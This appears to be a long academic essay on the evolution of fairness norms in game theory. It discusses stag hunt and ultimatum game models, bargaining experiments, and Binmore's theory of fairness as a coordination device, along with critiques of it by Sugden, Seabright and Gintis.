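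Suppose all the players hunt stag, half of them modest and half greedy. Each earns C/3 on average. If H is greater than C/3, anyone who switches to hare does better, so this unequal arrangement is unstable. Fair stag hunters earn C/2 and have no reason to switch as long as H is less than C/2. When H is less than C/3, hunting hare, sharing the stag equally, and dividing it unequally are all stable.

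Wagner set C at 4, varied H from 0.05 to 1.6, and ran 50,000 random starts for each value. Among the populations that ended up hunting stag, equal division was always more common than the 71.7 per cent found in the demand game alone. When H was above 4/3, it was the only division that occurred. When H was small relative to C, stag hunting was also more common than in the ordinary stag hunt.

With the hare option, equal division makes up a larger share of the surviving partnerships because unequal ones are more likely to collapse. Stag hunters earn something only when they meet other stag hunters, which reduces the payoffs of modest, fair and greedy hunters in the same proportion. Hare hunters therefore slow the competition between the three demands but do not change its direction. A population whose stag hunters were heading for unequal division will either reach it or stop hunting stag altogether.

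This may still be part of how real norms evolved, since partnerships that leave some members worse off than they would be alone tend not to last. But the people who would receive the smaller share are protected only if they have a good alternative. In Wagner's model, everyone can hunt hare equally well and chooses whether to do so before bargaining begins. If only some people could support themselves alone, the others would not be protected.

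### The assumption of symmetry

The players are interchangeable in all of these models. Alexander and Skyrms make this explicit by describing the two people dividing the money as not "especially entitled, or especially needy". They derive equal division from two of Nash's conditions, efficiency and symmetry, but symmetry does not apply when the players' positions differ.

The players also cannot see any difference between themselves and their partners. Suppose instead that they can tell who reached the cake first, and that everyone demands 2/3 when first and 1/3 when second. If each person is first half of the time, everyone averages 1/2 and no cake is wasted. A newcomer who always demands half gets nothing from partners who arrived first, and so averages 1/4. This unequal rule is as efficient as equal division and just as hard to invade. If the visible difference were permanent, such as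 group membership, the same people could receive the smaller share every time.

When both players would get nothing without an agreement, equal shares, equal gains and the Nash bargaining solution all give the same division, so a population that has evolved to demand half could be following any of these rules. Equal shares differ from the other two once one player has more to fall back on, as Eve did when an income of 0.4 during the talks raised her share to 0.7. Skyrms's models cannot predict which division people would call fair in such cases, because all their players have equally strong bargaining positions.

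## What people treat as fair in bargaining experiments

In the ultimatum game, a responder who wants only money should accept any positive offer, because refusing it leaves both players with nothing. The economist Werner Güth and his colleagues first ran the game as an experiment in 1982, and responders have been refusing low offers since. Among students in industrial countries, most proposers offer between 40 and 50 per cent, and responders refuse offers below 20 per cent about half the time, giving up their own share to deny the proposer a larger one.

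The offers are less puzzling than the refusals. A proposer who tries to keep £8 and is refused half the time averages £4, whereas an even split reliably brings in £5. A selfish proposer who knows how responders behave would therefore offer close to half. Some of the generosity seems genuine, because many people still give something away in the dictator game, where the second player cannot refuse. But an evolutionary account mainly has to explain why people turn down free money, since one would expect selection or imitation to remove such a habit.

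### Fifteen small-scale societies

Students may be unusual, so the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues took the game to fifteen small-scale societies of farmers, herders and hunters. Pairs played once, anonymously, for roughly a day's local wage or more. Average offers ranged from about 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to about 58 per cent among the Lamelara, who hunt whales in Indonesia. Machiguenga responders refused only one offer, though most offers were low. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some responders refused offers of more than half. A desire for money or for equal shares would not easily explain those refusals. Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and depended more on cooperation outside the family.

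This variation fits local conventions better than it fits a single human taste for equal shares. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, draws on a related experiment from the same project, in which the anthropologist Jean Ensminger asked the Orma of East Africa to contribute to a common fund. Her research assistants immediately recognised it as "the 'harambee' game", after the Swahili word for village collections that pay for projects such as schools. The Orma contributed generously even though, unlike in a real harambee, nobody could punish those who gave nothing.

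Binmore concludes that people in the laboratory apply a norm from the repeated dealings of everyday life, where it is an equilibrium, to a game in which it may not be one. He expects them to drop it with enough practice. The cross-cultural project can't test this because, as far as he can tell, the subjects never played the same game twice.

### Slow unlearning

Experiments with repeated play support Binmore in some games. Somewhat more than half of subjects cooperate the first time they play the Prisoners' Dilemma. Binmore cites two surveys of games about contributing to a common fund, in which about 90 per cent of subjects end up contributing nothing. But behaviour in the ultimatum game hardly changes over ten or so rounds, even when each round brings a new opponent. Binmore's explanation is that the players have little to unlearn. Every division in the ultimatum game is a Nash equilibrium,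 so whatever split the players' norm prescribes, they are already at or near an equilibrium.

John Gale, Binmore and Larry Samuelson worked this idea out in 1995, and Andreozzi (2022), in *Ken Binmore*, illustrates it with a small version of the game. A proposer divides four euros and can make either a high offer of two euros, which the responder always accepts, or a low offer of one. Let p be the share of proposers who make the high offer and q the share of responders who would refuse the low one. A high offer earns the proposer 2 and a low offer earns 3(1 − q) on average, so the high offer is better when q is above one third. A responder who would refuse low offers earns 1 − p less than one who accepts everything. Under the replicator dynamics,

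dp/dt = p(1 − p)(3q − 1)

dq/dt = −q(1 − q)(1 − p).

The second equation is never positive, so the share of responders who refuse low offers never grows. But it may shrink so slowly that low offers disappear first. Suppose that 90 per cent of proposers make high offers and 90 per cent of responders refuse low ones. A proposer who switches to the low offer then earns an average of 30 cents instead of 2 euros, whereas a responder who starts accepting low offers gains only 10 cents on average. Proposers therefore have much more reason to keep to the norm than responders have to abandon it. Once all proposers make high offers, responders who would refuse low ones lose nothing, because they never receive any.

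Dividing one equation by the other shows that p/[q(1 − q)²] stays constant as the population evolves. If 90 per cent of proposers make high offers (p) and 90 per cent of responders would refuse low ones (q) at the start, the share who would refuse falls only to about 89.4 per cent by the time low offers disappear. The population reaches fair offers whenever q starts above one third and p starts above (27/4)q(1 − q)². If 90 per cent of responders would refuse at the start, 7 per cent of proposers making high offers is enough, but if only half would refuse, it takes about 85 per cent. Exactly one third of all possible starting states lead to fair offers.

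If a few proposers keep making low offers by mistake, refusing them always costs responders money, and the share who refuse drifts down towards one third, where high offers stop being more profitable than low ones. Random choices by responders help to counter this decline. Suppose newcomers who choose between their two actions by tossing a coin continually replace a small fraction of the players on each side. In the four-euro game, fair offers then last only if this fraction is at least 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8, times as large among responders as among proposers. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson expect responders to choose randomly more often than proposers because mistakes near the fair equilibrium cost responders less. Whether the difference is that large is an empirical question.

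The argument explains how a norm of refusing low offers can survive among people who gain nothing by refusing, but not where the norm came from. It would apply equally to a norm of offering 30 per cent, provided that enough responders refused anything less, so something else must explain why the usual norm is close to half.

### Reputation and the choice of partners

In a 2000 model by Martin Nowak, Karen Page and Karl Sigmund, responders can gain from refusing small offers. According to Torsell's summary in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, proposers can find out how responders have behaved in the past, and they offer more to those with a record of rejecting small amounts.

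The four-euro game shows why this could work. Suppose that a fraction r of proposers know the responder's record and offer one euro to those who accept low offers and two to those who refuse them. If the other proposers always make the high offer, a responder who refuses low offers gets 2 on average and one who accepts them gets 2 − r, so refusing is better whenever r is above zero. But if the other proposers always make the low offer, refusers average 2r and accepters get 1, so more than half of proposers must know the record for refusing to be better. Reputation can therefore maintain an existing norm of fair offers more easily than it can establish one.

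In most experiments, though, the players are anonymous and no later partner learns what a responder did. Reputation could still explain the refusals if people learned, or inherited, a habit of refusing in settings where others were usually watching. This would be the same mismatch between everyday life and the laboratory that Binmore describes.

Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Stéphane Debove explain fairness by partner choice. Someone who gets a poor offer can leave and find another partner, so people who regularly offer too little lose partners to those who offer more. In a simple version, each meeting produces one unit to divide, and each person is equally likely to make the offer. A responder who leaves always finds a new partner, but the delay reduces the next deal to a fraction δ of its value. Since that deal is worth one half on average before the delay is counted, the responder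 accepts any offer of at least δ/2. When δ is 0.9, proposers have to offer 45 per cent. As finding a new partner becomes easier, the offer approaches an even split.

This derivation depends on the two parties having equally good prospects elsewhere. If one person proposes in only one meeting out of ten and their partners propose in the other nine, the next meeting is worth only a tenth of a unit to that person, who can expect offers of 9 per cent. Partner choice therefore gives a reason why fairness might evolve towards half, but also why it might follow bargaining power. Under this account, people who regard an equal split as fair do so because their ancestors usually dealt with partners who had similar alternatives.

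### An evolved dislike of inequality

The explanations so far leave open what goes on in the responder's mind. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people dislike inequality itself. In their model, a person who receives x while the other receives y has utility

x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0),

where α measures how much the person minds being behind and β how much they mind being ahead. A responder offered a share s below one half compares s − α(1 − 2s) with the zero that both would get after a refusal, and so refuses if

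s < α/(1 + 2α).

With α = 1, for instance, the responder refuses any offer below one third of the total. A dislike of inequality that makes people refuse money seems like a disadvantage, so an evolutionary account needs to explain how it could survive.

Torsell studies this in the demand game instead of the ultimatum game, using the indirect evolutionary approach, in which players choose according to their preferences but the amount of the resource they obtain determines how fast their type spreads. One type cares only about its own amount. The fair-minded type values an outcome at its own amount minus a quarter of the difference between the two players' amounts, whichever player is ahead. In several earlier models of this kind, preferences for fairness spread because players could recognise each other's type, which Torsell's players can't do.

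Each player has one partner for life. The pair divides ten units fifty times, and each player demands 2.5, 5 or 7.5 units each time. Players start with random beliefs about what their partner will demand, then raise the probability they assign to whatever demand the partner has just made. They choose the demand with the highest expected utility. The average amounts over 100,000 simulated lifetimes for each pairing were as follows.

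| | Against a selfish partner | Against a fair-minded partner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish player | 228 | 223 |
| Fair-minded player | 236 | 234 |

The fair-minded type earns more against both kinds of partner, so it takes over from any starting state in which it is present, under the replicator dynamics or any other process in which higher-earning types grow faster. Torsell simulated 1,000 finite populations of 200 players, and the fair-minded type took over in 990. Even when it started with twenty members or fewer, it took over in 77 of 87 runs.

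Fair-minded players have an advantage over selfish partners because they are harder to push into a low demand. A selfish player who expects the partner to demand either 5 or 7.5 will demand 2.5 once the probability of the higher demand exceeds one half, while a fair-minded player does so only once it exceeds five sevenths. About 90 per cent of mixed pairs end up sharing equally, 7.2 per cent settle on the unequal division that favours the fair-minded player, and only 2.1 per cent settle on the one that favours the selfish player. Two fair-minded players reach an equilibrium after about three rounds on average, compared with six for two selfish players, so they waste less of the resource on failed or overcautious demands.

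The result is less general than the word "fair-minded" suggests, because much of the benefit comes from resisting small shares. A type that resisted small shares but did not mind large ones might do at least as well, and Torsell's populations contain no such type. Torsell warns that other kinds of preference could change the outcome, and that inequity aversion may be harmful in other games. The advantage almost disappears when the unequal demands are 4 and 6 instead of 2.5 and 7.5. The two types then earn the same against selfish partners and differ by only one unit against fair-minded ones.

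### Objections to inequity aversion

Binmore and the economist Avner Shaked doubt that inequity aversion explains the experiments. Fehr and Schmidt claimed to have estimated the parameters from ultimatum games and used them to predict behaviour in other games. Shaked objected that the ultimatum data only narrow the parameters to a range. Under their formula, giving the other player one unit reduces a lead by two, so anyone with β above one half prefers an even split to being ahead. A proposer with a β of 0.55 and one with a β of 0.95 would therefore both offer half, but predictions for other games may depend on which value is correct.

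Binmore quotes Fehr and Schmidt's reply that they chose β = 0.6 because it "seemed more plausible to us". He answers that this value also happens to give a better fit than others in the range to the data they claimed to predict. His objection succeeds against their claim to have predicted the data, because they chose the value by judgement instead of estimating it from earlier data. It does not show that people are indifferent to inequality, and Fehr and Schmidt could still fix the parameters and test them on new games.

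Binmore raises a broader objection, reporting that no preferences defined only over the two players' money could fit the results of his own experiments on two-stage ultimatum games, whatever the parameters. *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) reviews two experiments that also suggest this. In one, proposers could demand either 80 per cent or a single alternative. Responders refused the 80 per cent demand much more often when the alternative was an even split than when it was 20 or 100 per cent. The 80 per cent demand gave both players the same amounts each time, so responders must also have cared about what the proposer could have done instead.

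In the other experiment, proposers chose between demanding 85 per cent and demanding a more moderate amount. They demanded 85 per cent much less often when the moderate amount was exactly 50 per cent than when it was 45 or 55. A person who dislikes inequality should find all three moderate amounts fairly similar, so the preference for an exact half is easier to explain if people are following a rule.

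Refusals may also have more than one motive. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) combines the Fehr–Schmidt utilities with a moral concern, the weight a person gives to what would happen if the other player used the same strategy. In this model, a person refuses some positive offers if and only if they have some spite, meaning they put a negative weight on the other player's payoff when they are behind, so moral concern alone never leads to such a refusal. But when spite is low, a stronger moral concern raises the offers people make and the lowest offer they will accept.

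Using estimates from an earlier experiment, Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe predict that two types of people refuse low offers. One type gives nothing in the dictator game and the other gives a substantial share. This agrees with earlier findings that both generous and ungenerous people punish low offers, although the predicted thresholds for refusal are lower than experimenters observed. If the prediction is right, some responders refuse mainly because they don't want the other player to get ahead, so not every refusal is a defence of fairness.

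The evolutionary explanations can be combined. Partner choice or reputation might have made near-equal offers common, and people might keep making them in anonymous games because they are slow to unlearn the habit, which is driven by a dislike of falling behind. The ultimatum evidence alone does not distinguish between these possibilities. It does show that proposers in most societies do not take everything their position would seem to allow, so fairness norms do not closely follow the power to make the only offer. Experiments that vary what people get without an agreement are a better test, because the Nash solution gives an exact prediction for them.

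### Exit options

In *An outside option experiment* (1989), Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested the strategic analysis of exit options against the common practice of treating them as disagreement payoffs. In the earlier example, where Eve could leave for 0.4, the strategic analysis gives her 0.5 and the common practice gives her 0.7.

The strategic prediction did better in the experiment than the conventional one. Self-interest alone would lead Eve to accept half despite her option of 0.4, so her acceptance does not show that she has a sense of fairness. To detect a fairness norm that resists power, experimenters therefore need to give bargainers a kind of power that self-interested people would use.

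### How far agreements follow disagreement payoffs

Disagreement payoffs that players receive automatically if they fail to agree are power of this kind. If two players are dividing a sum of money and each values money in proportion to the amount, the Nash solution gives each player their own disagreement payoff plus half of what remains after both disagreement payoffs are subtracted. Adding a pound to a player's own disagreement payoff should raise that player's share by 50p, and adding a pound to the other player's should lower it by 50p. Anbarci and Feltovich add the sizes of these two effects to get a score, where 1 means agreements move as far as the Nash solution predicts and 0 means they do not move at all.

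In one experiment, 176 subjects at the University of Aberdeen bargained in pairs over £10. They first earned their disagreement payoffs by spending five minutes turning strings of letters into numbers, at 15p per string. Some subjects had longer strings, which made the payoffs unequal, but the subjects didn't know how the difficulty varied. One group then played the demand game. In the other group, each pair had two minutes to exchange proposals by computer, and either player could accept the other's proposal. In about a quarter of the pairs, one player had a disagreement payoff of more than £5 and so would lose money by agreeing to an even split.

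The table gives the scores for pairs who reached an agreement, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Demand game | Exchange of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Neither disagreement payoff above £5 | 0.25 (0.05 to 0.46) | 0.68 (0.47 to 0.88) |
| One disagreement payoff above £5 | 0.72 (0.55 to 0.89) | 0.87 (0.72 to 1.02) |

For a pair with disagreement payoffs of £4 and £2, the Nash solution is £6 and £4. If they would have split the money evenly had their disagreement payoffs been equal, a score of 0.25 implies about £5.25 and £4.75 in the demand game, and a score of 0.68 implies about £5.68 and £4.32 when they can exchange proposals.

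Equal splits account for much of the shortfall. When neither disagreement payoff was above £5, 54 per cent of agreements in the demand game and 42 per cent of those reached by exchanging proposals were equal splits. When one was above £5, these figures dropped to 5 and 8 per cent. People were willing to ignore a moderate difference in power for the sake of an equal split, but hardly anyone accepted one that gave them less than their disagreement payoff.

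Earlier experiments that Anbarci and Feltovich review also found that agreements moved less than predicted. Kahn and Murnighan (1993) varied patience, the risk of breakdown and outside options, and found between 48 and 88 per cent of the predicted response, depending on the measure. Fischer and colleagues (2007) varied disagreement payoffs in a modified demand game and found roughly three quarters of the predicted response. In their own earlier study, Anbarci and Feltovich assigned disagreement payoffs at random between 5 and 45 per cent of the total. They found about 40 per cent of the predicted response in the demand game and 60 per cent when the players could exchange proposals.

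Subjects in Hoffman and Spitzer (1982) favoured equality much more strongly. They bargained face to face, and both players had to sign a record of their agreement. Many agreed to equal splits even though one player could have had around 80 per cent of the money without any agreement. The contrast with the anonymous Aberdeen pairs suggests that norms of equal sharing limit the use of bargaining power more when people have to face each other, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

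Risk aversion doesn't work as an alternative explanation under the standard assumptions. Anbarci and Feltovich point out that the predicted score is still exactly 1 if people's aversion to a given gamble doesn't depend on their wealth, and at least 1 if it falls with wealth in the usual way.

Uncertainty about what the other player will demand explains more. In the demand game, two players whose demands add up to slightly more than the total lose all the gains from agreement, and half is the safest guess about what someone else will ask for. A player can therefore demand half without thinking it especially fair. Exchanging proposals removes much of this risk, and the score rises from 0.25 to 0.68. A concern for fairness therefore explains at most the remaining third of the predicted response, and the convenience of an even split may account for some of that.

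The scores support partial tracking of power. Agreements moved with disagreement payoffs in all four conditions, which rules out a norm of equal shares that ignores power. Only one condition is consistent with full tracking, the one in which players could exchange proposals and one of them had a disagreement payoff of more than half the money. Even there, a score near 1 does not prove that people were dividing the gains equally. The score would also be 1 if the stronger player got exactly their disagreement payoff and the weaker player got the rest, because the stronger player's share would rise by a pound for each pound added to their own disagreement payoff and would not depend on the other player's.

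This pattern could come from a norm that evolved among people in similar positions and that people now apply in unequal ones, or from a norm that follows power but allows only a few simple divisions. If the weaker party's position slowly got worse, equal shares might last under the first norm until the stronger party would do better without an agreement. Under the second, people might come to regard a new division as fair well before then.

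The experiments record what people agreed to, not what they thought was fair, so they can't settle which of these is right. They were also short. The Aberdeen subjects bargained only five times each, against changing opponents, and disagreement payoffs had somewhat larger effects in the last round than in the first. The increase was at best weakly significant, so it remains unclear whether longer experience would bring agreements all the way to the Nash solution, as Binmore's emphasis on learning suggests it would.

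## Binmore's theory of fairness as a coordination device

In *Game Theory and the Social Contract*, Binmore presents a fairness norm as a convention that evolved to coordinate behaviour on one equilibrium of a society's "game of life". This theory is why he expects people to unlearn norms that do not suit the game they are playing.

Binmore makes four linked claims. First, a society's working arrangements are an equilibrium of the game its members play with one another throughout their lives. Second, that game has a great many equilibria. Third, fairness evolved because it lets people settle on one of these equilibria quickly, without a fight or a leader. Fourth, all the fairness norms people actually use share a structure, in which the parties settle on what they would have agreed to if they had not known which of them they would be. The first two claims follow fairly directly from the folk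 theorem, if its conditions hold. The last two distinguish the theory and draw most of the objections.

Binmore has small problems in mind, such as who goes through a door first or how much of a popular dish each guest takes. People usually solve these without discussion, and often without noticing a problem. Binmore thinks moral philosophers have misunderstood fairness by concentrating on the cases people argue about, where the norm has failed.

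### The game of life and the game of morals

The game of life covers everything people can do to and for one another, and they play it repeatedly. Physics, biology and the available technology fix its rules, so nobody can break them. People can break the laws of a state, and the police officers and judges who enforce those laws are also players who need their own reasons to do their jobs. Binmore concludes that a social contract, his term for the common understandings by which a society coordinates, can last only if it is an equilibrium of the game of life.

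The game of morals is a fiction that helps describe how people choose among these equilibria. As Ślepowroński explains, the players enter it between rounds of the game of life, and any of them can then appeal to the original position. They bargain over which equilibrium to follow as if they did not know which player they would turn out to be. The honeymoon couple might agree in this way to alternate between boxing and ballet. The game of morals cannot enforce this agreement, but the agreement can last because alternating is also an equilibrium of the game of life.

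On Binmore's account, people at the dinner table coordinate on the deal that this bargaining procedure would have produced, without going through the procedure or working out its result.

The philosopher John Rawls introduced the original position to find principles for a society's basic institutions, and the economist John Harsanyi used much the same device to defend utilitarianism. Rawls's parties do not know their class, wealth or talents, so they cannot tailor the principles to their own advantage. Binmore's players know all about Adam and Eve, including how well placed each of them is, and only pretend not to know which of the two they are. Their disagreement point is the current arrangement, so existing advantages carry over into the bargain. The economist Robert Sugden, commenting on Binmore's lecture, notes that Harsanyi assumes everyone compares people's utilities in the same way,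 whereas Binmore lets the parties make different comparisons and bargain over the result.

### Empathetic preferences

To bargain in the original position, the parties need preferences between being Adam in one situation and being Eve in another. Binmore calls these preferences empathetic. In an example Ślepowroński takes from him, someone would rather be Eve wearing a fig leaf than Adam eating an apple, knowing that Eve is modest and that Adam likes apples but does not mind being naked. This person judges Eve's situation by Eve's tastes and Adam's by Adam's. The original position therefore avoids an old objection to the golden rule, that other people may not want what you would want in their place.

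Empathetic preferences do not require sympathy. A sympathetic person wants Eve to do well and may give something up for her. Someone with empathetic preferences may not care about her at all, just as a poker player can work out what an opponent wants without wanting them to get it.

Harsanyi showed that, under mild conditions, empathetic preferences amount to a rate of exchange between Adam's units of utility and Eve's. Someone who imagines being Adam or Eve adopts that person's ranking of outcomes, including gambles, and with it that person's utility scale. Only the rate of exchange between the two scales is then left to set. Binmore sets it with social indices, one for each person, and he attributes the indices that people apply to strangers to cultural evolution.

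### From sharing food to exchanging identities

Natural selection modifies what already exists, so Binmore looks for a history of the original position in which every step is small. He begins with insurance among vampire bats, which are likely to die after about sixty hours without food. A bat that has fed will sometimes regurgitate blood for a hungry roostmate, and is much more likely to do so if the roostmate has helped it before. Even unrelated bats share in this way. Because they deal with each other repeatedly, they can insure each other against hunger without a binding contract.

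Human foragers had a similar problem. Suppose that each day either Adam or Eve, with equal probability, brings home four units of food and the other brings nothing, and that the benefit of food is the square root of the amount a person eats. Without sharing, each gets a benefit of 2 on half the days and nothing on the rest, for an average of 1. If they always split the catch, each gets √2, or about 1.41, every day. When they make this pact, neither knows who will be lucky on any given day, which Binmore calls a veil of uncertainty. Each therefore has to weigh the interests of two future selves, one lucky and one hungry.

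A veil of ignorance replaces one of these future selves with another person. Binmore suggests that family life made this possible. According to Hamilton's rule, evolution should lead animals to care about relatives in proportion to how closely they are related, so Adam should value a full cousin's fitness at one eighth of his own. People who already weighed the interests of their future selves and their relatives only had to combine the two habits.

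In Binmore's account, people first extended fairness norms to strangers by mistake. They treated a newcomer, perhaps someone who had married into the clan, as kin. Behaviour that suits one game usually does badly in another, and selection then removes it. Occasionally, though, the behaviour is also an equilibrium of the new game, and the group then has a way to coordinate with outsiders.

The step from insurance to imagined identities is a large one, because the value of an insurance pact depends on the real odds. Suppose that Adam is the lucky one on three days out of four. On his own he averages 1.5, which is more than the 1.41 he would get from equal shares, so he has no reason to join an equal pact. Eve averages only 0.5 on her own, so she would gain a great deal from one. Behind a veil of ignorance, with an even chance of being Adam or Eve, both would want the equal pact, because it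 offers 1.41 instead of an average of 1. But a creature that had evolved to insure itself would have learned to use the real odds, and Binmore's history does not explain why it would replace them with even ones.

### What enforcement changes

Rawls and Harsanyi both assume that people will honour the imagined agreement. Rawls appeals to a natural duty to support just institutions, and Harsanyi to moral commitment. Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, calls this wishful thinking. He argues that the parties will reach a utilitarian agreement if an outside power enforces it and a proportional one if nothing does.

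Let x_A and x_E be Adam's and Eve's payoffs under a proposed agreement, s_A and s_E their payoffs under the current arrangement, and w_A and w_E their social indices. If someone will enforce whatever the parties agree, each party faces a simple gamble, with an even chance of being Adam or Eve. Provided that they use the same indices, both value the agreement at

½(x_A/w_A) + ½(x_E/w_E).

Both therefore want the agreement that maximizes this. That agreement is the weighted utilitarian solution, where each person's weight is one divided by their index. Rawls avoids this result by having the parties judge an agreement by its worst outcome instead of its average. Binmore thinks Harsanyi reasons correctly here, because Rawls can reach his conclusion only by abandoning the standard theory of decisions under risk.

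Without enforcement, a party who dislikes the role that chance assigns can refuse to accept it and call for another draw. Suppose that an agreement gives Adam the larger gain, once the indices have put both gains into common units. Whoever turns out to be Eve then has a reason to ask for a new draw, which offers an even chance of the larger gain. Only an agreement with equal gains in common units gives nobody a reason to ask:

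(x_A − s_A)/w_A = (x_E − s_E)/w_E.

The efficient agreement that meets this condition is the proportional solution.

The Meeting Game shows the difference when Adam and Eve have equal indices. With enforcement they choose location 8, where Adam gains 36 and Eve gains 16. Without enforcement, whoever turns out to be Eve would prefer a new draw, worth 26 on average, to her gain of 16. The next Eve would also want a new draw, so the matter would never be settled. At location 6 each gains 24, and neither would do better with a new draw. Without enforcement, then, each gains 2 units less on average.

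The smaller of the two gains is also largest at location 6, where it is 24, compared with 20 at location 7 and 18 at location 5. The proportional solution therefore agrees with Rawls's rule of favouring the worst-off, if one applies the rule to gains in common units. This is why Binmore accepts something close to Rawls's conclusion while rejecting his argument for it.

This derivation depends mainly on the right to a new draw. *The evolution of fairness norms* (Seabright 2006) attributes the egalitarian result to the requirement that people who do badly have no reason to walk away from the social contract. That requirement is too weak to produce equal gains, because Eve gains 16 at location 8 and would lose that gain by walking away. The result also assumes that asking for a new draw doesn't reduce the asker's payoff. If asking reduced it by 5 units, location 7 would survive too, since Eve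 gains 20 there and a new draw would be worth only 20 to her (25 minus 5).

Allowing any new draw is also odd, because Eve was always Eve and no draw can change that. Binmore replies that a theorist who invents a game must take its rules seriously, as a novelist must with an invented world. This makes the derivation consistent, but it doesn't show that real people reason, or evolved to behave, as if such draws were available.

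Binmore finds some empirical support in experiments by social psychologists, who report that people call a division fair when each person's gain is proportional to their worth. Worth may mean status, effort, merit or need, depending on the context. The finding has the same form as the proportional solution, but it is a weak test unless the experimenter can measure worth independently of the division. Otherwise one can choose the indices afterwards to fit almost any efficient division from which both people gain.

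### Drivers at a crossroads

Sugden agrees with Binmore that morality has a natural history, but he doubts that people solve everyday problems in the way the theory describes. In his comment on Binmore's lecture, he considers two drivers who approach a crossroads from opposite directions, one of them turning across the other's path. On Binmore's theory, each driver would reconstruct a bargain behind a veil of ignorance, using their own comparisons of utility and a guess at the other driver's. In Sugden's experience, whoever arrives first goes first. He follows this rule because he has learned that others do. When another driver breaks it, this seems unfair to him because it harms him and he had good reason to expect the driver to follow the rule. He suggests that the rule spread because it is easy to learn and to apply to new situations.

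Binmore replies that there are two ways to interpret a Nash equilibrium. On the rational interpretation, an authoritative book on how to play a game must recommend a Nash equilibrium, because otherwise some player would have a reason to ignore its advice. On the evolutionary interpretation, a Nash equilibrium is a point where selection or imitation stops changing how players behave. A theorist can therefore use rational calculation to predict where evolution will end, without claiming that anyone calculates. Binmore admits that this method is speculative.

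The reply explains why Binmore can write about rational bargainers without believing that drivers are rational bargainers, but it does not answer Sugden's objection about which equilibrium evolution selects. Reason and evolution may lead to different equilibria, and some populations in Skyrms's models settled into wasteful mixtures of modest and greedy players that no one would sensibly recommend. To support Binmore's theory, the process that spreads conventions would have to favour the ones people would choose in the original position, which are not necessarily the easiest to learn.

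Other means of coordination raise the same difficulty. Ślepowroński points out that people also coordinate by obeying leaders, responding to prices and copying prestigious people. Binmore sets leaders aside because he believes our foraging ancestors had none. The absence of leaders would not rule out coordination through prestige or a simple custom like Sugden's.

Recent psychology suggests a compromise. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) describes a theory on which people approximate the result of a negotiation with as little effort as they can. Usually they follow a precedent or a simple rule. When circumstances change or the rule fits badly, they may imagine what the parties would agree to if they could talk, which psychologists call virtual bargaining. Drivers would then follow Sugden's rule at most crossings, and use something like a bargain when one of them is taking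 an injured passenger to hospital. But people who bargain virtually ask what the actual parties would agree to if each knew who they were. Evidence that people think this way would support Binmore's comparison of fairness with bargaining, but not his claim that the bargain takes place behind a veil of ignorance.

### Why a closely watched group would need justice

Seabright asks why a sense of justice would have evolved under Binmore's assumptions. In Binmore's theory, people cooperate with non-relatives because others would notice and punish cheating. If members of early bands watched one another that closely, they also met often enough to bargain openly, and a person with scruples would have lost out to one who bargained hard. If they watched one another less closely, a shared sense of justice might have helped them coordinate, but determined cheats would have undermined any agreement.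 For example, a forager who found honey while alone in the forest could have eaten some and hidden the rest.

Seabright considers the possibility that bands watched each other well enough to punish cheats but not well enough to bargain. He thinks it unlikely, partly because a group needs to meet only occasionally to agree on its rules. But he underrates the number of decisions involved. A band can agree in one evening to share meat, but it can't foresee every injury and quarrel, and haggling over each one takes time. Binmore's fairness norm would save that time, but so would a few simple customs of the kind Sugden describes. The two objections are therefore stronger together, because early groups may have needed a quick way to coordinate but not the original position.

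How closely people must watch each other depends on how cooperation can fail. In the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma from earlier, if a player who cheats is caught with probability q, cooperation is worthwhile when δ(1 + q) is at least 1. If δ is 0.9, a one-in-nine chance of detection is enough, so patient partners can keep cooperating even when most cheating would go undetected.

False accusations are a more serious problem, especially in larger groups. Suppose that thirty honest people end all cooperation after any apparent breach, and that each has a 2 per cent chance per round of seeming to cheat. Cooperation then has a 45 per cent chance of ending in any round. Seabright cites an argument by Gintis that even slightly unreliable retaliation can make cooperation break down. Binmore's partial answer is that people in close groups rarely use such drastic punishments. They begin with a cooler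 greeting and move on to ridicule and boycotts before they expel anyone. Mistakes do less harm when punishments are milder, but milder punishments also deter less, and the folk theorem alone does not show that a band of thirty could find a workable balance.

Gintis and Seabright both reject the assumption that people care only about themselves and their kin. In *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, Gintis argues that evolution has made humans emotionally inclined to embrace prosocial rules, and denies that moral rules are solutions to a bargaining problem. Seabright emphasises reciprocity, people's tendency to return kindness and avenge cheating even when doing so is not in their interest. A few such people can change how everyone behaves, because selfish people will imitate them to gain a reputation for trustworthiness. The trait can spread if others can recognise it. Seabright mentions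 a theory that laughter evolved as a sign of goodwill because it is hard to fake.

Binmore asks what evidence there is for such internal commitments, since cooperation in the Prisoners' Dilemma fades with practice. Seabright answers that this is less true of other games, such as the ultimatum game. He also thinks modern institutions depend on these motives. Courts and police forces can cope with a few entirely selfish people, but he expects they would collapse if every judge and officer were like that. This is a good reply to Binmore's treatment of officials as self-interested players, although it concerns modern states more than the bands in which fairness evolved.

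Neither critic thinks the objection destroys the theory. Gintis calls Binmore's reliance on the folk theorem more tactical than strategic, and Seabright says the theory would be stronger if norms could help to enforce agreements as well as select them. But Seabright's amendment would weaken Binmore's case for the proportional solution, which assumes that nothing commits people to the imagined deal. If people feel bound by a fair agreement even when it goes against their interests, that feeling partly enforces the deal. Those who draw the worse role might then accept it, and Binmore's argument would no longer exclude utilitarian agreements.

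### Egalitarian foragers

Binmore's main historical evidence comes from hunter-gatherer societies that survived into the twentieth century. He reports a strong consensus among anthropologists that purely foraging peoples, from the Kalahari to Greenland and Australia, had no bosses and shared food, especially meat, very equally. Because these peoples lived far apart and in very different environments, Binmore infers that the structure of fairness is part of human genetic inheritance. He compares fairness to language, in that all humans share the structure but the social indices vary between cultures, as French differs from Japanese.

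According to Binmore, foragers hoard food when they can get away with it and watch enviously what everyone else has, so he does not think they share because they are unusually kind. In some societies, Eve may take some of Adam's food if she thinks he has too much, and Adam cannot stop her if the others agree with her.

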